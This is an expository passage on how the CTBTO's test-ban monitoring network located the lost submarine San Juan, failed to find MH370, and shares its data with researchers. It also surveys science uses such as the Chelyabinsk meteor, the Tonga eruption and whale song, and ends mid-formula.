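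Researchers at France's atomic energy commission used reflected sound to estimate the submarine's location. In *Analysis of Hydroacoustic Signals Associated to the Loss* (2019), Vergoz, Cansi and colleagues identified 14 late-arriving signals and matched each to an island, an underwater mountain or part of the continental slope. Most were of little use for this, because a long slope can reflect sound from many points along its length. The researchers chose two reflections from small features whose positions they knew precisely.

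They then solved for the submarine and the depth charge together. There were six unknowns:

- the latitude, longitude and time of the San Juan's noise
- the exact time of the depth charge, whose position was already known
- the average speed of sound on the way to Ascension and on the way to Crozet

They had seven arrival times to set against these, four from the San Juan and three from the depth charge. With the depth charge, they could measure the speed of sound on each route instead of relying on ocean models, which had failed to reproduce the arrival times. Their estimate was 3.5 kilometres from the wreck, and their ellipse shrank from 13,000 to 1,400 square kilometres. In the journal version, Vergoz, Cansi and colleagues (2021) report that the ellipse became 100 times smaller.

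Ross Heyburn of AWE Blacknest, a British centre that studies nuclear test monitoring, separately estimated the location using standard methods. His coordinates were about 11 kilometres from the wreck.

| Analysis | Arrivals used | Distance from wreck | Area of ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and colleagues | Direct, two hydrophone stations | 19.8 km | 33,659 km² |
| Nielsen and colleagues | The same, plus a seismometer | 19.0 km | 748 km² |
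| Heyburn | Standard methods | About 11 km | – |
| Vergoz and colleagues, 2019 | Direct, plus two reflections | 3.5 km | 1,400 km² |
| Dall’Osto | Direct, plus one bent path | Within 1 km | – |

The ellipses are only roughly comparable because their size depends heavily on the errors each team assumed. More importantly, the French and American results appeared after Ocean Infinity had found the wreck. Both methods involve choosing which late arrivals to use, which is easier to do well when the wreck's location is known. The physics is sound and the two teams reached similar positions by different methods, so the improvement is probably real, but a blind test on another event would show how much of it remains when the location is unknown.

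A weak signal, still not fully explained, also reached Crozet 1,234 seconds before the main one, from a more southerly direction. Sound does not travel through seawater fast enough to arrive that early, so Nielsen and colleagues suggest that it made part of the journey through Antarctic sea ice, where it travels more than twice as fast. To gain so much time, it would have needed to cover more than 3,000 kilometres in the ice. Their hypothesis needs more evidence than one weak signal.

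### Explosion or implosion

The Argentine navy spoke of an explosion, but a submarine that sinks too deep makes a similar noise when the water crushes its hull. The recordings offer a way to tell them apart. An underwater explosion creates a bubble of gas that expands, collapses and rebounds, which sends out a second pulse shortly after the first. For TNT, a standard formula gives the delay in seconds:

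T = 2.11 W^(1/3) / (z + 10)^(5/6)

W is the size of the charge in kilograms and z is its depth in metres. For the December depth charge, 102 kilograms at 30 metres, the formula gives a delay of 0.46 seconds. The recorded delay was 0.45 to 0.46 seconds.

The San Juan's signal also had a second pulse, about a third of a second after the first. Comparing the two stations weakened what had first looked like evidence of an explosion. An explosion's bubble sends its pulses out equally in all directions, so the delay between them should be the same everywhere. For the depth charge, Vergoz and colleagues measured a delay of 0.454 seconds on every path, to within a thousandth of a second. For the San Juan, the delay varied from 0.314 to 0.354 seconds, depending on the station and the path. Nielsen and colleagues also found a difference between the stations and concluded that the echoes did not support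 an explosion.

The French researchers attribute the differing delays to two separate impulses at different places on the submarine. A listener off one end of the hull would hear them closer together in time than a listener off the other end. Sound travels 59 metres in the 0.04 seconds between the shortest and longest delays, so the impulses were at least 30 metres apart. That distance fits within the 67-metre submarine and would make sense if two sections of the hull had collapsed one after the other.

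The acoustic pattern shows two sources but is not enough to prove that both were implosions. Still, a hull failing under pressure explains the pattern more naturally than two explosions in quick succession. According to Infodefensa (2018), Bruce Rule, a retired US naval analyst who had studied the losses of two American submarines, had already concluded from the signal that the hull imploded.

The strength of the noise is less informative. El Marplatense reported that the CTBTO told Argentina the source was about 12 times as energetic as the air guns used in seabed surveys, and the French researchers thought it more energetic than the depth charge. Nielsen and colleagues warn against the comparison with the depth charge. In their model, moving a source from a depth of 50 metres to 300 cuts the loss on the way to Ascension by about 15 decibels, so the same noise arrives some 30 times stronger.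 Nobody knows how deep the San Juan was when it made the noise, so a loud signal could mean that the source was powerful or that it was deep.

### What Argentina and the CTBTO gained

The acoustic estimate gave Argentina a position good enough to search, without Argentina paying more than its normal contribution. The Ocean Infinity contract alone cost $7.5 million, and a search without the estimate would have had to cover much more of the submarine's route. The crew's families learned where the wreck was, and investigators had a precise time for the event.

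The case gave the CTBTO useful practice in its main task, detecting nuclear tests. Its hydrophones detected the December depth charge even though a one-kiloton nuclear test would release almost 10,000 times as much energy. According to Dall'Osto, the network should locate a test to within 1,000 square kilometres, but the ellipse from the hydrophones alone was more than 30 times that size. For a real test at sea, late arrivals could help to shrink the ellipse towards that target. The CTBTO has since paid for the French analysis software to handle hydroacoustic data, and it distributes the software to national data centres so that other governments can use the same techniques.

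The search for the San Juan is also an unusually convincing example for publicity because, unlike the search for the lost airliner MH370, it ended with a wreck whose position anyone could compare with the calculated one. CTBTO lists the case among the network's wider benefits, and *Acoustics in Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty context* (2025), a German article on monitoring explosions, still uses it as one of four worked cases.

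The political benefit is harder to find. In a 2021 statement published by CTBTO (2022), Argentina expressed "profound gratitude" for the help and called the case a clear demonstration of what the civil and scientific uses contribute. This is warmer than its position in 2005, when it worried that sharing tsunami data would reward the United States for not ratifying. But the two positions are compatible, because in 2005 Argentina was concerned about who received the data, not whether they were useful.

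Argentina had also ratified the treaty long before the submarine sank, and thanks in a speech are not evidence of extra money or other practical support. At most, the case gave Argentina another reason to keep supporting the treaty.

The detection of the San Juan may have worried other navies. Vergoz and colleagues point out that any member state with access to the raw data can reproduce their detections. The recordings that located the submarine came from British and French islands, so a government that wanted to conceal the loss could not have done so by switching off its own stations, as Russia may have done in 2019.

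## Flight MH370: what the hydrophones could and could not show

Three years before the San Juan sank, the same network failed to help find Malaysia Airlines flight MH370. The Boeing 777 disappeared on 8 March 2014 on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. It probably hit the Indian Ocean less than 2,000 kilometres from an IMS station, but nobody has convincingly linked any sound in the recordings to it.

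### An arc instead of a position

The aircraft stopped transmitting 38 minutes into the flight, and radar last detected it off northern Sumatra. After that, the only trace was a series of automatic exchanges, known as handshakes, with a communications satellite. The timing of each handshake gave the aircraft's distance from the satellite but not its direction, so the possible positions formed an arc. Investigators call the line for the last handshake, at 00:19 UTC, the seventh arc, and they think the aircraft ran out of fuel and came down near it.

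*The Operational Search for MH370* (2017), the final report of the ATSB, the Australian bureau that led the underwater search, puts the arc's length at more than 3,000 kilometres. With allowance for errors and a possible glide, the area where the aircraft could have been covered about 1.2 million square kilometres. One good bearing from a hydrophone station would have narrowed the search considerably. The station at Cape Leeuwin, in south-western Australia, is about 1,600 kilometres from the arc, and at that range a one-degree error moves the bearing line by only about 28 kilometres.

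### Why a crash is hard to detect

An aircraft that dives into the sea has plenty of energy:

E = ½mv²

A 200-tonne aircraft flying at 200 metres per second has 4 gigajoules of kinetic energy, about as much as a tonne of TNT releases. A collapsing submarine hull releases energy roughly equal to the water pressure times the volume of air inside, which is also about 4 gigajoules for 1,000 cubic metres of air at a depth of 400 metres. But the aircraft has that much energy only in a fast dive. At 70 metres per second, close to landing speed, it has 0.5 gigajoules, and in a controlled ditching it would lose much of that while skidding.

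The depth of the noise probably matters more than its energy. A hull that collapses hundreds of metres down can send sound straight into the deep sound channel, but an aircraft makes its noise at the surface. As sound bends on its way through the water, its angle to the horizontal, θ, and its speed, c, obey Snell's law:

cos θ / c = constant

To stay in the channel, sound heading upwards must level out (cos θ = 1) before it reaches the surface, at a depth where the speed of sound, c, is lower than at the surface. For sound that started at the surface, the constant cos θ/c is too small to allow this, so the sound always returns to the surface if the seabed and the layers of water are level.

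Most of the noise from a crash heads steeply down, then bounces between the seabed and the surface, losing energy each time, as Duncan and Dall'Osto explain in *Long-range underwater acoustic detection of aircraft surface impacts*. They describe two ways it can still enter the sound channel. The seabed may slope down towards the receiver, so that each reflection flattens the sound's path by twice the angle of the slope, or the aircraft may hit the water where the channel comes close to the surface.

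Airgun shots from two survey ships on the morning MH370 was lost showed that a sloping seabed can help sound reach distant hydrophones. Both ships were off north-western Australia, one over a fairly flat seabed 1,000 metres down and the other over the continental slope in 260 metres of water. The IMS hydrophones at Diego Garcia, more than 4,000 kilometres away, picked up only the shots from the ship over the slope.

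Hydrophones can detect a crash. In April 2019 a Japanese F-35 fighter hit the Pacific at supersonic speed, and hydrophones near Wake Island recorded it from some 3,000 kilometres away. Duncan and Dall'Osto found that both favourable conditions applied there. A 20-tonne fighter at the speed of sound has about 1.2 gigajoules of kinetic energy, less than a third as much as a diving airliner, so the location probably helped more than the force of the impact.

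### The signal off Western Australia

CTBTO scientists checked the recordings from Cape Leeuwin and Diego Garcia soon after the disappearance and found nothing of interest, according to Curtin University's *Curtin researchers in search for acoustic evidence of MH370*. When the search moved to the southern Indian Ocean, the university's acousticians in Perth recovered some non-IMS recorders from a site 40 kilometres west of Rottnest Island. One had recorded a clear low-frequency signal just after 01:30 UTC. The researchers then rechecked the Cape Leeuwin data and found a matching signal, almost buried in background noise.

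The full study, by Alec Duncan and two colleagues, is an appendix to the ATSB report. The signal reached Cape Leeuwin at 01:34:50, and they calculated a bearing of 301.6 degrees, roughly north-west, from the delays between its arrivals at the three hydrophones there. They then estimated the distance to its source from the difference between its arrival times at Cape Leeuwin and Rottnest.

A letter from ATSB (2015) to an Australian Senate committee puts the most likely source of the noise at 5.93°S, 77.22°E, and its time at about 00:39. That time is within the period when the aircraft should have hit the water, between 00:19 and 00:51. But the location is nearly 5,000 kilometres from Cape Leeuwin and far from the seventh arc. For the source to be on the arc, the difference in arrival times would have to be 17 seconds shorter than the one measured, and the researchers estimated their error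 at 7 seconds at most.

The distance is valid only if both sites recorded the same event, so the researchers estimated how likely a coincidence was. The Rottnest recorder had picked up two such pulses in five hours, a rate λ of 0.00011 per second. An unrelated pulse would have had to arrive within a window T of 280 seconds to look like a match. The chance of exactly one doing so is

P = λT e^(−λT) ≈ 0.03

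If a is the probability that one would give to a common source before looking at the timing, Bayes' theorem raises it to

a / (a + 0.03(1 − a))

An initial probability of 50% becomes 97%. The researchers called this analysis "somewhat unsatisfactory", since they had little data for the rate and no good way to choose a value for a. But the result makes a link with the aircraft less likely. If the two signals were unrelated, the one at Cape Leeuwin could have come from anywhere along its bearing, including the arc. But a noise from the arc would have started at 01:16, 25 minutes after the latest likely time of the crash. Wreckage imploding as it sank might explain the delay.

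The researchers thought the most likely source was a natural event, probably a small seismic one. Cape Leeuwin had recorded an average of about one event a day from that direction over five years, although most fell on a single day. Duncan put the chance of a link with the aircraft at less than 20%, according to the Associated Press's *Unusual underwater sounds may hold links to MH370* (2014).

The noise could be the crash only if the satellite analysis were badly wrong and the aircraft had hit the water somewhere that strengthened the signal reaching Cape Leeuwin. The researchers found only one such place along the bearing that fitted the timing, an undersea ridge just south of the Maldives. Where the ridge rises to about 1,000 metres below the surface, it would make the signal 100 times more intense. On the measured bearing its top is 2,200 metres down and would help little, but the shallower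 part is less than a degree away, within the bearing's margin of error.

Diego Garcia, only about 550 kilometres from the supposed source, should have been a good place to check. Its southern hydrophones recorded no matching signal, though noise from the airguns made a faint one hard to find. *Seismic and hydroacoustic analysis relevant to MH370*, a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, was also hampered by the airguns. It found an interesting arrival at Cape Leeuwin, but noise from an Antarctic ice event interfered with it. The study calls its results "rather inconclusive" and suggests they may point to a crash farther south, the opposite direction from the Curtin signal.

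### Comparing MH370 with known crashes

Usama Kadri, a mathematician at Cardiff University, has repeatedly analysed the same recordings. His method estimates the distance to a source from how the sound's frequency changes, so it needs only one station. In *MH370*, an article for The Conversation, Kadri explains that an early study narrowed the crash site to two possible points. He then revised the calculation because the waves speed up when they travel through an elastic sea floor. The revised study, from 2019, listed four sound events, according to Live Science's *Ocean Microphones May Have Recorded Lost Malaysian Jet's Crash*. One was fairly close to the search area, and two were thousands of miles away in the northern Indian Ocean.

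The distances from this method are hard to trust. It placed the signal Curtin had studied about 1,900 kilometres from Cape Leeuwin, well under half the distance Curtin calculated from two recording sites.

In 2024 Kadri tried a better approach, starting with aircraft whose fate was known. Kadri obtained about 100 hours of IMS recordings, which the CTBTO gives to outside researchers under contract, and searched them for signals from ten crashes roughly 2,200 to 4,700 kilometres away. The study reported a signal for all ten. The F-35 crash produced a sharp pulse of about six seconds, but other signals were much less clear. Airguns may have distorted the signal attributed to AirAsia flight 8501, and a strong signal at Cape Leeuwin around the time of the Lion Air flight 904 crash may have had another source.

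Ten matches out of ten do not establish a reliable detection rate, because some of the weaker matches may be coincidences. Kadri knew when and where each aircraft had crashed, and could accept any short noise that arrived at about the right time from about the right direction. Kadri put the probability of a coincidence below 3% for a ten-minute window and a tolerance of two degrees, and below 12% for 20 minutes and five degrees. These figures seem to assume that unrelated noises come equally from all directions, but noises from airguns and Antarctic ice do not.

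Kadri found one weak candidate signal at Cape Leeuwin, on a bearing of 306 degrees at about 00:54 UTC. Sound takes about 17 and a half minutes to travel there from the arc, so a crash at the time of the last handshake should have been audible at about 00:37. The candidate signal arrived 17 minutes after that, so it could have come from the crash only if the aircraft stayed in the air for at least ten minutes after the handshake. Kadri could not confirm the signal at Diego Garcia, where the airgun noise was four to eight times stronger than the signal would have been. In The Conversation's *Flight MH370*, Kadri described the findings as "not conclusive".

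Kadri has since dropped the candidate signal. *Unveiling Hydroacoustic Signatures of Aircraft Crashes*, Kadri's poster for the CTBTO's science conference in September 2025, reported no plausible signal within the expected window at either station.

| Signal, 8 March 2014 | Bearing | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Leeuwin, 01:34:50 UTC | 301.6° | Source far from the arc; similar signals are common |
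| Cape Leeuwin, about 00:54 | 306° | About 17 minutes late; no match at Diego Garcia |
| Diego Garcia, about 01:59 | 93° | Curtin judged it a small earthquake near Java |

*A Candidate Site for MH370 That Can Be Searched Quickly and Soon* (2026), a guest article on a website run by independent investigators, interprets the earthquake near Java as the sound of the wreck. The recordings contain several unexplained noises, so people can usually find one that fits the crash site they prefer.

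### The dispute over the missing sound

Kadri argues that a violent crash near the arc should have produced a clear signal at Cape Leeuwin. Cardiff University's *Underwater signals generated by open sea airplane crashes could be key* quotes Kadri as saying there were "no impediments to filter out the signal" on the way there. Duncan and Dall'Osto answer that an open path helps only sound that has entered the deep sound channel. They compared MH370 with the F-35 and concluded that the airliner was much less likely to be detected. But they modelled the path along the 301.6-degree bearing to judge the Curtin signal, so their result does not show how well sound would travel from every part of the arc.

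How the aircraft hit the water also matters. A controlled ditching would send no sound into the deep channel, according to Robert Parker, a former US naval intelligence officer quoted in Popular Mechanics' *A New Clue From the Night MH370 Vanished* (2026). But the evidence favours a violent crash. The last satellite data suggest a steep descent, and the ATSB concluded from recovered debris that the crew had not configured the aircraft for a ditching. A violent crash makes the missing sound more puzzling, which is the strongest part of Kadri's case.

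Dall'Osto has also become more sympathetic to Kadri's view. In the Popular Mechanics article, Dall'Osto agrees that a crash could have been loud enough to detect and thinks the noise from the north-western Indian Ocean could have come from MH370, but offers no new recording that would overcome the earlier objections.

The same article revealed an unpublished 2016 study by Jean-Yves Royer, a French marine scientist. In March 2014 Royer had eight hydrophones at six sites in the southern Indian Ocean to study earthquakes and whales. They stored their recordings on board, so his team had no data until it retrieved the instruments in early 2015, and it lost the hydrophone nearest the presumed crash area while doing so. The others had recorded five events around the time of the crash, two of which other researchers already knew from IMS data. None was an impact near the arc. The study is a second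 null result from separate instruments, but it lacks data from the hydrophone most likely to have detected the crash.

Kadri proposes to settle the question by setting off explosions or firing airguns along the arc, with about the energy of a high-speed impact. Argentina's depth charge had a similar purpose in the San Juan search. If Cape Leeuwin recorded the test clearly, the lack of a similar signal in 2014 would be evidence against a violent crash nearby. That lack would mean little if the station did not detect the test.

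The charges would have to go off very near the surface, at several places with different seabeds, and in similar background noise. A charge at a depth of several hundred metres would put sound into the channel far more easily than an aircraft could, and would make the station seem better at detecting crashes than it is. The test would still cost little compared with searching the seabed, and it is surprising that nobody has done it.

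### Where the seabed search stands

No seabed search has been based on a hydrophone signal. Searchers have relied on the satellite data and on models of how debris drifted to Africa and the islands of the western Indian Ocean. The Australian-led search covered more than 120,000 square kilometres without finding the aircraft, and the governments suspended it in January 2017. Ocean Infinity, the company that found the San Juan, searched farther along the arc in 2018 and also found nothing.

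Ocean Infinity returned under a contract that pays it $70 million only if it finds the wreck. It searched from 25 to 28 March 2025 and from 31 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, with interruptions for bad weather. Malaysia's investigators reported in March 2026 that neither phase had found the aircraft (Nelson, 2026, *No luck for Ocean Infinity in latest hunt for MH370*). By then the company had mapped more than 140,000 square kilometres since 2018.

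In June 2026 Malaysia extended the contract by a year, and the search resumed on 6 December. *Malaysia confirms resumption of Ocean Infinity search for MH370* (Gartland, 2026) gives the target area as 7,428.54 square kilometres. The vessel Armada 86 05 will search it for a total of 60 days, with breaks.

If the company finds the wreck, researchers will be able to test the recordings against a known position. They could work out when the sound of the crash should have reached Cape Leeuwin, and whether the seabed at the site would have helped or hindered its transmission.

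### How much the silence can prove

The absence of a signal is evidence only to the extent that a crash would have produced one. Suppose that someone was 90% confident in the arc before listening to the recordings, and that a crash anywhere else would have gone unnoticed. If d is the chance that the hydrophones would have detected a crash near the arc, the confidence left after hearing nothing is

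0.9(1 − d) / (0.9(1 − d) + 0.1)

| Chance of detecting a crash near the arc | Confidence in the arc after silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 47% |

The starting confidence is only an example, but the table explains much of the disagreement. Someone who agrees with Duncan about the physics can ignore the silence, while someone who thinks detection was nearly certain has good reason to doubt the arc. The ten known crashes are too few and too varied to determine d, which would differ between a dive and a ditching. For now, the silence makes a violent crash near the arc somewhat less likely, but it cannot rule one out or show where else to look.

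The network also had large gaps in 2014. Cape Leeuwin has only one group of three hydrophones, while the other five hydrophone stations have two, according to CTBTO's *Technical description of the IMS Hydroacoustic Network* (2026). The present station at the Crozet Islands did not exist yet. At Diego Garcia, airguns masked faint signals at the southern hydrophones, and the northern group failed the same month when its cable broke 189 kilometres offshore.

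When Crozet was certified in June 2017, CTBTO announced that the hydroacoustic part of the network was complete, but the northern half of the Diego Garcia station was still sending no data. That half was repaired in 2026, after a 12-year outage. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* says the repair gave the network full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time.

The repair cannot recover anything from 2014, but it would help with another loss in the Indian Ocean. With Cape Leeuwin, Crozet and both halves of Diego Garcia working, analysts would have a better chance of getting crossed bearings, which they never had for MH370. Airgun noise would still interfere, and sound from the surface would still not enter the channel easily.

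### Publicity without a find

The MH370 work has kept the CTBTO's hydrophones in the news for 12 years. Scientific American carried a report on the Curtin signal in 2014, and new studies have brought more coverage since. Many readers probably learned from these stories that a test-ban monitoring network exists. But headlines about microphones that may have recorded the crash also gave people, including the passengers' families, hopes that the evidence did not justify.

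The CTBTO was more careful than the university researchers, who made bolder suggestions under their own names. Its scientists said early on that they had found nothing of interest, then helped Curtin check the timing of its signal. No search ship went to the wrong place because of IMS data, so the CTBTO never had to answer for an expensive mistake. It accepted Kadri's poster in 2025, which suggests that it does not find the subject embarrassing.

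The failure is also little evidence of how well the network detects nuclear tests, its main job. Even a one-kiloton test releases about 1,000 times the energy of an airliner diving at 200 metres per second, and detecting an underwater test would not depend on a splash at the surface. The detection of the San Juan three years later was a good public answer to the concern that a network unable to detect a Boeing 777 could miss a bomb.

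The case probably helped the CTBTO slightly by making it better known, and there is little sign that it won or lost the organization any political support. Finding the aircraft might have done more, because most of the passengers came from Malaysia and China, and it would have been a visible service to China, whose ratification the treaty still needs. But Argentina's response in the San Juan case suggests that even success might have earned little more than gratitude.

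## Research access through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre

Usama Kadri searched for signs of crashing aircraft in recordings that the CTBTO supplied under contract. The CTBTO handles such requests through its virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC), which gives research organisations free access to selected IMS data. Researchers submit a request form, sign a contract and connect remotely to the archive in Vienna. Many of them have no role in arms control, so the scheme shows how widely governments will share the data outside emergencies such as a threat to a coast or a missing crew.

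### A rule written for contractors

By 2000 the Secretariat wanted help developing the monitoring system from outside scientists, who needed recordings to work on. That November, member states approved a policy that let the Secretariat share data with organisations under contract "to do work for the PTS" (Provisional Technical Secretariat). The detailed rules, CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors*, date from the Commission's next session.

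A contractor could have only the data its task required, could not pass them on, and lost access when the contract ended. Governments also withheld some material entirely, including anything on specific verification cases and the bulletins that apply the Vienna centre's criteria for screening out natural events. Without those bulletins, contractors could study the signals but could not see which events the centre still listed as possible explosions.

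The policy limits the data to research on the monitoring system "or for the purposes stated in the contracts". That last phrase could cover only work the Secretariat has commissioned, or any purpose it will accept in a contract, such as counting whales. vDEC, which opened in 2011, depends on the broader reading. Its users sign a contract that *CTBTO Virtual Data Exploitation Centre (VDEC) as a Way to Access Data* (Kusmierczyk-Michulec, Phiri and colleagues, 2023) describes as "zero-cost". A biologist who wants whale recordings therefore formally becomes an unpaid contractor.

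Randy Bell, then director of the data centre, told Oleson that there had once been concern about using the data for anything except test monitoring, but that the 2004 tsunami changed governments' minds. In 2011 the CTBTO set up its Science and Technology conferences to stay in touch with researchers. The European Union helped pay for vDEC, according to Bisallah (2017), of Nigeria's atomic energy commission.

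### From proposal to paper

Applications have to come from organisations, since the CTBTO does not normally sign vDEC contracts with individuals. The applicant fills in a web form and emails a description of the project and the purpose of the data. Data centre staff judge whether the project is scientifically viable and fits the policy, and the CTBTO tells applicants to allow two to four weeks for an answer. The current conditions, in the CTBTO's *vDec*, limit each project to a particular period and area, so a request for all the network's data would presumably fail.

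If the staff approve an application, every participant and the person legally responsible for the organisation must sign a confidentiality contract. The contract names at most three people who may request data, and they must give their nationality. The original procedures do not include this requirement. The CTBTO does not explain it, but it would show the staff when an application involves someone from a state outside the treaty. In 2015 the CTBTO hoped that researchers from non-signatory states would find partners through whom they could use some of the data, according to *Nuclear monitoring body urges scientists to use its data* (2015).

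Researchers then retrieve the data through an automatic request system, or staff send the files manually. Under the procedures, staff monitor automatic requests to ensure that nobody takes more data than the contract allows. If a project turns out to need data from another station, the Secretariat can propose an amendment.

Users may publish their findings but not the raw data. This rule looks stricter than the 2000 policy, which let authors include whatever data they needed "to reflect the scientific achievements".

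The procedures also require a contractor to send the Secretariat an advance copy of any paper or presentation. If the Secretariat raises no objection within five working days, the contractor may go ahead. Secretariat staff are supposed to check only that the work is limited to "scientific achievements". The author should add a disclaimer that the Secretariat is not responsible for the views expressed.

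This rule probably still applies, at least on paper, because the vDEC page still links to the old procedures as the governing policy, and paragraph 17 requires the Secretariat to write them into every contract that gives access to data. The conditions on the page do not mention the rule, and under them authors need only acknowledge the CTBTO as the source. But this omission means little, because the CTBTO has also published a version of those conditions that leaves out the three-person limit, which the procedures clearly impose.

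In practice the check seems to be light, since Kadri was able to publish bold suggestions about MH370. A paper arguing that an unexplained signal came from a failed missile test would be a harder case, because it would be both a scientific result and an accusation.

### About 16 contracts a year

CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) and its 2023 predecessor allow a comparison over time. Most official users get IMS data through their governments, and the table shows both routes.

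| Date | vDEC | Users authorised by their governments |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | – | 1,191 in 114 states |
| August 2023 | 192 contracts since 2011, researchers from 30 countries | – |
| August 2025 | 225 contracts since 2011, researchers from 33 countries | About 2,000 in 153 states |
| December 2025 | 28 active contracts, 60 users in 13 countries | – |

The CTBTO signed 33 vDEC contracts in the two years to August 2025, or 16 to 17 a year. The average for the previous 12 years was about 16. The archive has grown throughout that time, but the number of projects started each year has hardly changed. If about 16.5 contracts begin each year and 28 are active at any moment, the average contract lasts

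28 / 16.5 ≈ 1.7 years

which is enough for one or two papers or part of a doctorate.

The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, says the organization gets "many applications every year", according to The Astana Times' *Nuclear Test Ban Body Maintains Meaningful Engagement with Holdout States*. Either "many" means a few dozen or the staff reject a lot of applicants, and a count of refusals would show which is true.

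The numbers may also be small because many scientists don't need vDEC. CTBTO lets member states and their institutions use the data for disaster mitigation and research, so a university can ask its own national data centre. The Dublin Institute for Advanced Studies, which hosts Ireland's centre, describes it as a gateway for every research facility in the country. vDEC has 60 users, compared with 2,000 people who have government authorisation, although many of the 2,000 are officials and analysts who do no research.

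Official use is growing faster. CTBTO reports that national data centres received an average of 600 gigabytes a month through one live data service in 2024, and 1.8 terabytes a month by the end of 2025.

The number of contracts is a poor measure of scientific results because a contract only gives permission to use the data. Publications would be a better measure. About 100 papers had used or quoted the Fukushima readings by 2017, which suggests that a single event can lead to many publications. Conference attendance also points to wider interest. About 1,000 people registered for the CTBTO's science conference in 2015, and more than 2,100 took part in 2025, though by then people could attend online.

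The CTBTO most wants to reach researchers in poorer countries. Lassina Zerbo, its head in 2015, said that test monitoring was not a priority for many developing countries, so the organisation had to show them the "spin-offs". Bisallah argued that only greater use by researchers around the world, particularly in developing countries, could justify the money spent on vDEC. The centre is still far from that level of use, with active users in 13 countries.

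Hosting a station may help local science more than a contract does. Madagascar has had a seismic and an infrasound station since 2001. Gérard Rambolamanana, who runs the Antananarivo laboratory for both, credits the stations with training opportunities, links to foreign researchers and a "big jump" in local science and technology.

Zerbo also hoped that science could bring non-signatories closer to the treaty. In a February 2015 column in The Hindu, he urged Indian institutions to cooperate with the CTBTO. Nine people from India and 12 from Pakistan registered for that year's conference, but neither country has signed the treaty since.

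### A meteor over the Urals

The network's infrasound stations have produced some of its most striking science, partly because few other instruments can do the same job worldwide. Each station has four to 15 sensitive barometers, often spread over several square kilometres. Small differences in when a sound reaches each barometer reveal its direction, as they did with the hydrophones that recorded the San Juan. The stations mainly monitor waves that take between a quarter of a second and 50 seconds to complete one cycle.

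High-altitude winds strongly affect where such sound travels. On 26 January 2011, researchers set off 100 tonnes of explosives in Israel's Negev desert while collaborators from 20 states ran temporary sensors in 13 countries. Winter winds in the stratosphere carried the sound mainly eastwards, and three IMS stations detected it, the farthest 6,400 kilometres away, according to CTBTO (2012). In a similar experiment in August 2009, the winds blew the other way, and most detections were to the west. A station can therefore miss a large explosion downwind of it and record a smaller one upwind.

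The meteor that broke up over Chelyabinsk on 15 February 2013 provided a far larger test at no cost. Pierrick Mialle, an infrasound specialist at the CTBTO, told Oleson that staff soon suspected a meteor because the direction of the sound changed at the nearest stations. A meteor makes noise all along its path, so the direction of its sound shifts, unlike that of a bomb on the ground. The sound wave circled the planet more than once, and sensors in Alaska detected it three times.

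Alexis Le Pichon, of France's atomic energy commission, and colleagues in France, Germany, Canada and Vienna used the recordings to estimate the meteor's energy. Large explosions make slower waves than small ones, and American atmospheric nuclear tests had supplied a formula for the relation. For energies in this range it is

log₁₀(E/2) = 4.14 log₁₀ P − 3.61

where E is the energy in kilotons of TNT and P is the period of the strongest wave in seconds. The team's estimate was 460 kilotons, which corresponds to a period of about 28 seconds. The method is crude, because a 10% error in the period changes the energy by nearly half. But satellite sensors and videos of the fireball gave similar results.

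None of this needed vDEC. Le Pichon's institution runs the French national data centre, and Mialle, who worked on the study, was on the CTBTO's staff. The German national data centre has since worked with the University of Oldenburg and the CTBTO on a system to report the impacts of small asteroids in near real time.

### The eruption in Tonga

The eruption of Hunga Tonga-Hunga Ha'apai on 15 January 2022 was the most energetic volcanic explosion since Krakatau in 1883, according to the CTBTO's annual report for 2022 (CTBTO, 2023). All 53 working infrasound stations recorded it, the first time they had all recorded the same event (CTBTO, 2023). The pressure wave circled the Earth at least four times. Four laps are about 160,000 kilometres, which takes about six days at a typical speed of 310 metres per second.

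The other sensors added details that the pressure wave alone could not. Hydrophones picked up a low rumble across the Pacific and, like the infrasound stations, recorded another large event at 08:31 UTC, about four hours after the main explosion. Seismometers showed that the blast had set the whole planet vibrating slowly, in a pattern typical of a powerful source in the atmosphere.

The stations also recorded an early tsunami that arrived with the wave in the air. An ordinary tsunami crosses water 4,000 metres deep at about 200 metres per second, so it would need about 11 hours to travel the 8,000 kilometres from Tonga to Japan. The pressure wave covers that distance in about seven hours and moves the sea surface as it passes. This effect would be strongest where both waves travel at the same speed, which requires a depth of

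h = v²/g = 310² / 9.81 ≈ 9,800 metres

Only the deepest ocean trenches reach that depth, but a weaker push over thousands of kilometres can still raise a measurable wave. A warning centre that assumes the ordinary tsunami speed would predict the first movement of the sea hours too late.

The CTBTO's staff could analyse all this without permission. Outside scientists quickly published several studies with IMS data, one of them in the journal *Science*. University researchers would normally need a vDEC contract or a partner in a national data centre to get the infrasound recordings. Weather barometers around the world also recorded the pressure wave, so the main discovery did not depend on the IMS. The IMS arrays could also measure the direction of the sound and record the higher frequencies that most weather stations miss.

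This work can help protect aircraft from volcanic ash, which can choke jet engines. Mialle points out that many volcanoes have few instruments nearby. The CTBTO is working with the centre in Toulouse that warns aircraft about ash over its region, and with the UN's weather and civil aviation agencies. Infrasound can show that an eruption has begun, but not where the ash will go.

### A whale's song and the ocean's temperature

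Blue whales sing at frequencies low enough to travel hundreds of kilometres, and each population repeats its own song with little variation. Emmanuelle Leroy, Tracey Rogers and colleagues therefore compared the structure of an unidentified song, previously recorded in the central Indian Ocean, with the songs of known pygmy blue whales and of Omura's whale, a smaller species. They concluded in 2021 that it probably came from a separate population of pygmy blue whales.

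The team had recordings from six sites, including the IMS station at Diego Garcia, and could follow the song over nearly two decades. The number of songs at each site rose and fell with the seasons, which suggested that the whales move east and west across the Indian Ocean. A short research cruise could not have shown that. But the evidence is entirely acoustic, so biologists would need to find the whales and take skin samples to confirm that they are a distinct population. Song counts also don't show how many whales there are, because silent whales aren't recorded.

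Diego Garcia is one of the British, Australian and American hydroacoustic stations whose data have been freely available since 2014, so another team can check that part of the work without a vDEC contract. The whale team included Jean-Yves Royer, whose hydrophones belong to a French research network outside the IMS and also recorded on the day MH370 disappeared.

Measuring the ocean's temperature with sound relies on a simple fact, which is that sound travels about 4 metres per second faster for each degree that seawater warms. Over a path of length L, warming by an average of ΔT makes the sound arrive earlier by about

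Δt = (L/c²) × 4ΔT

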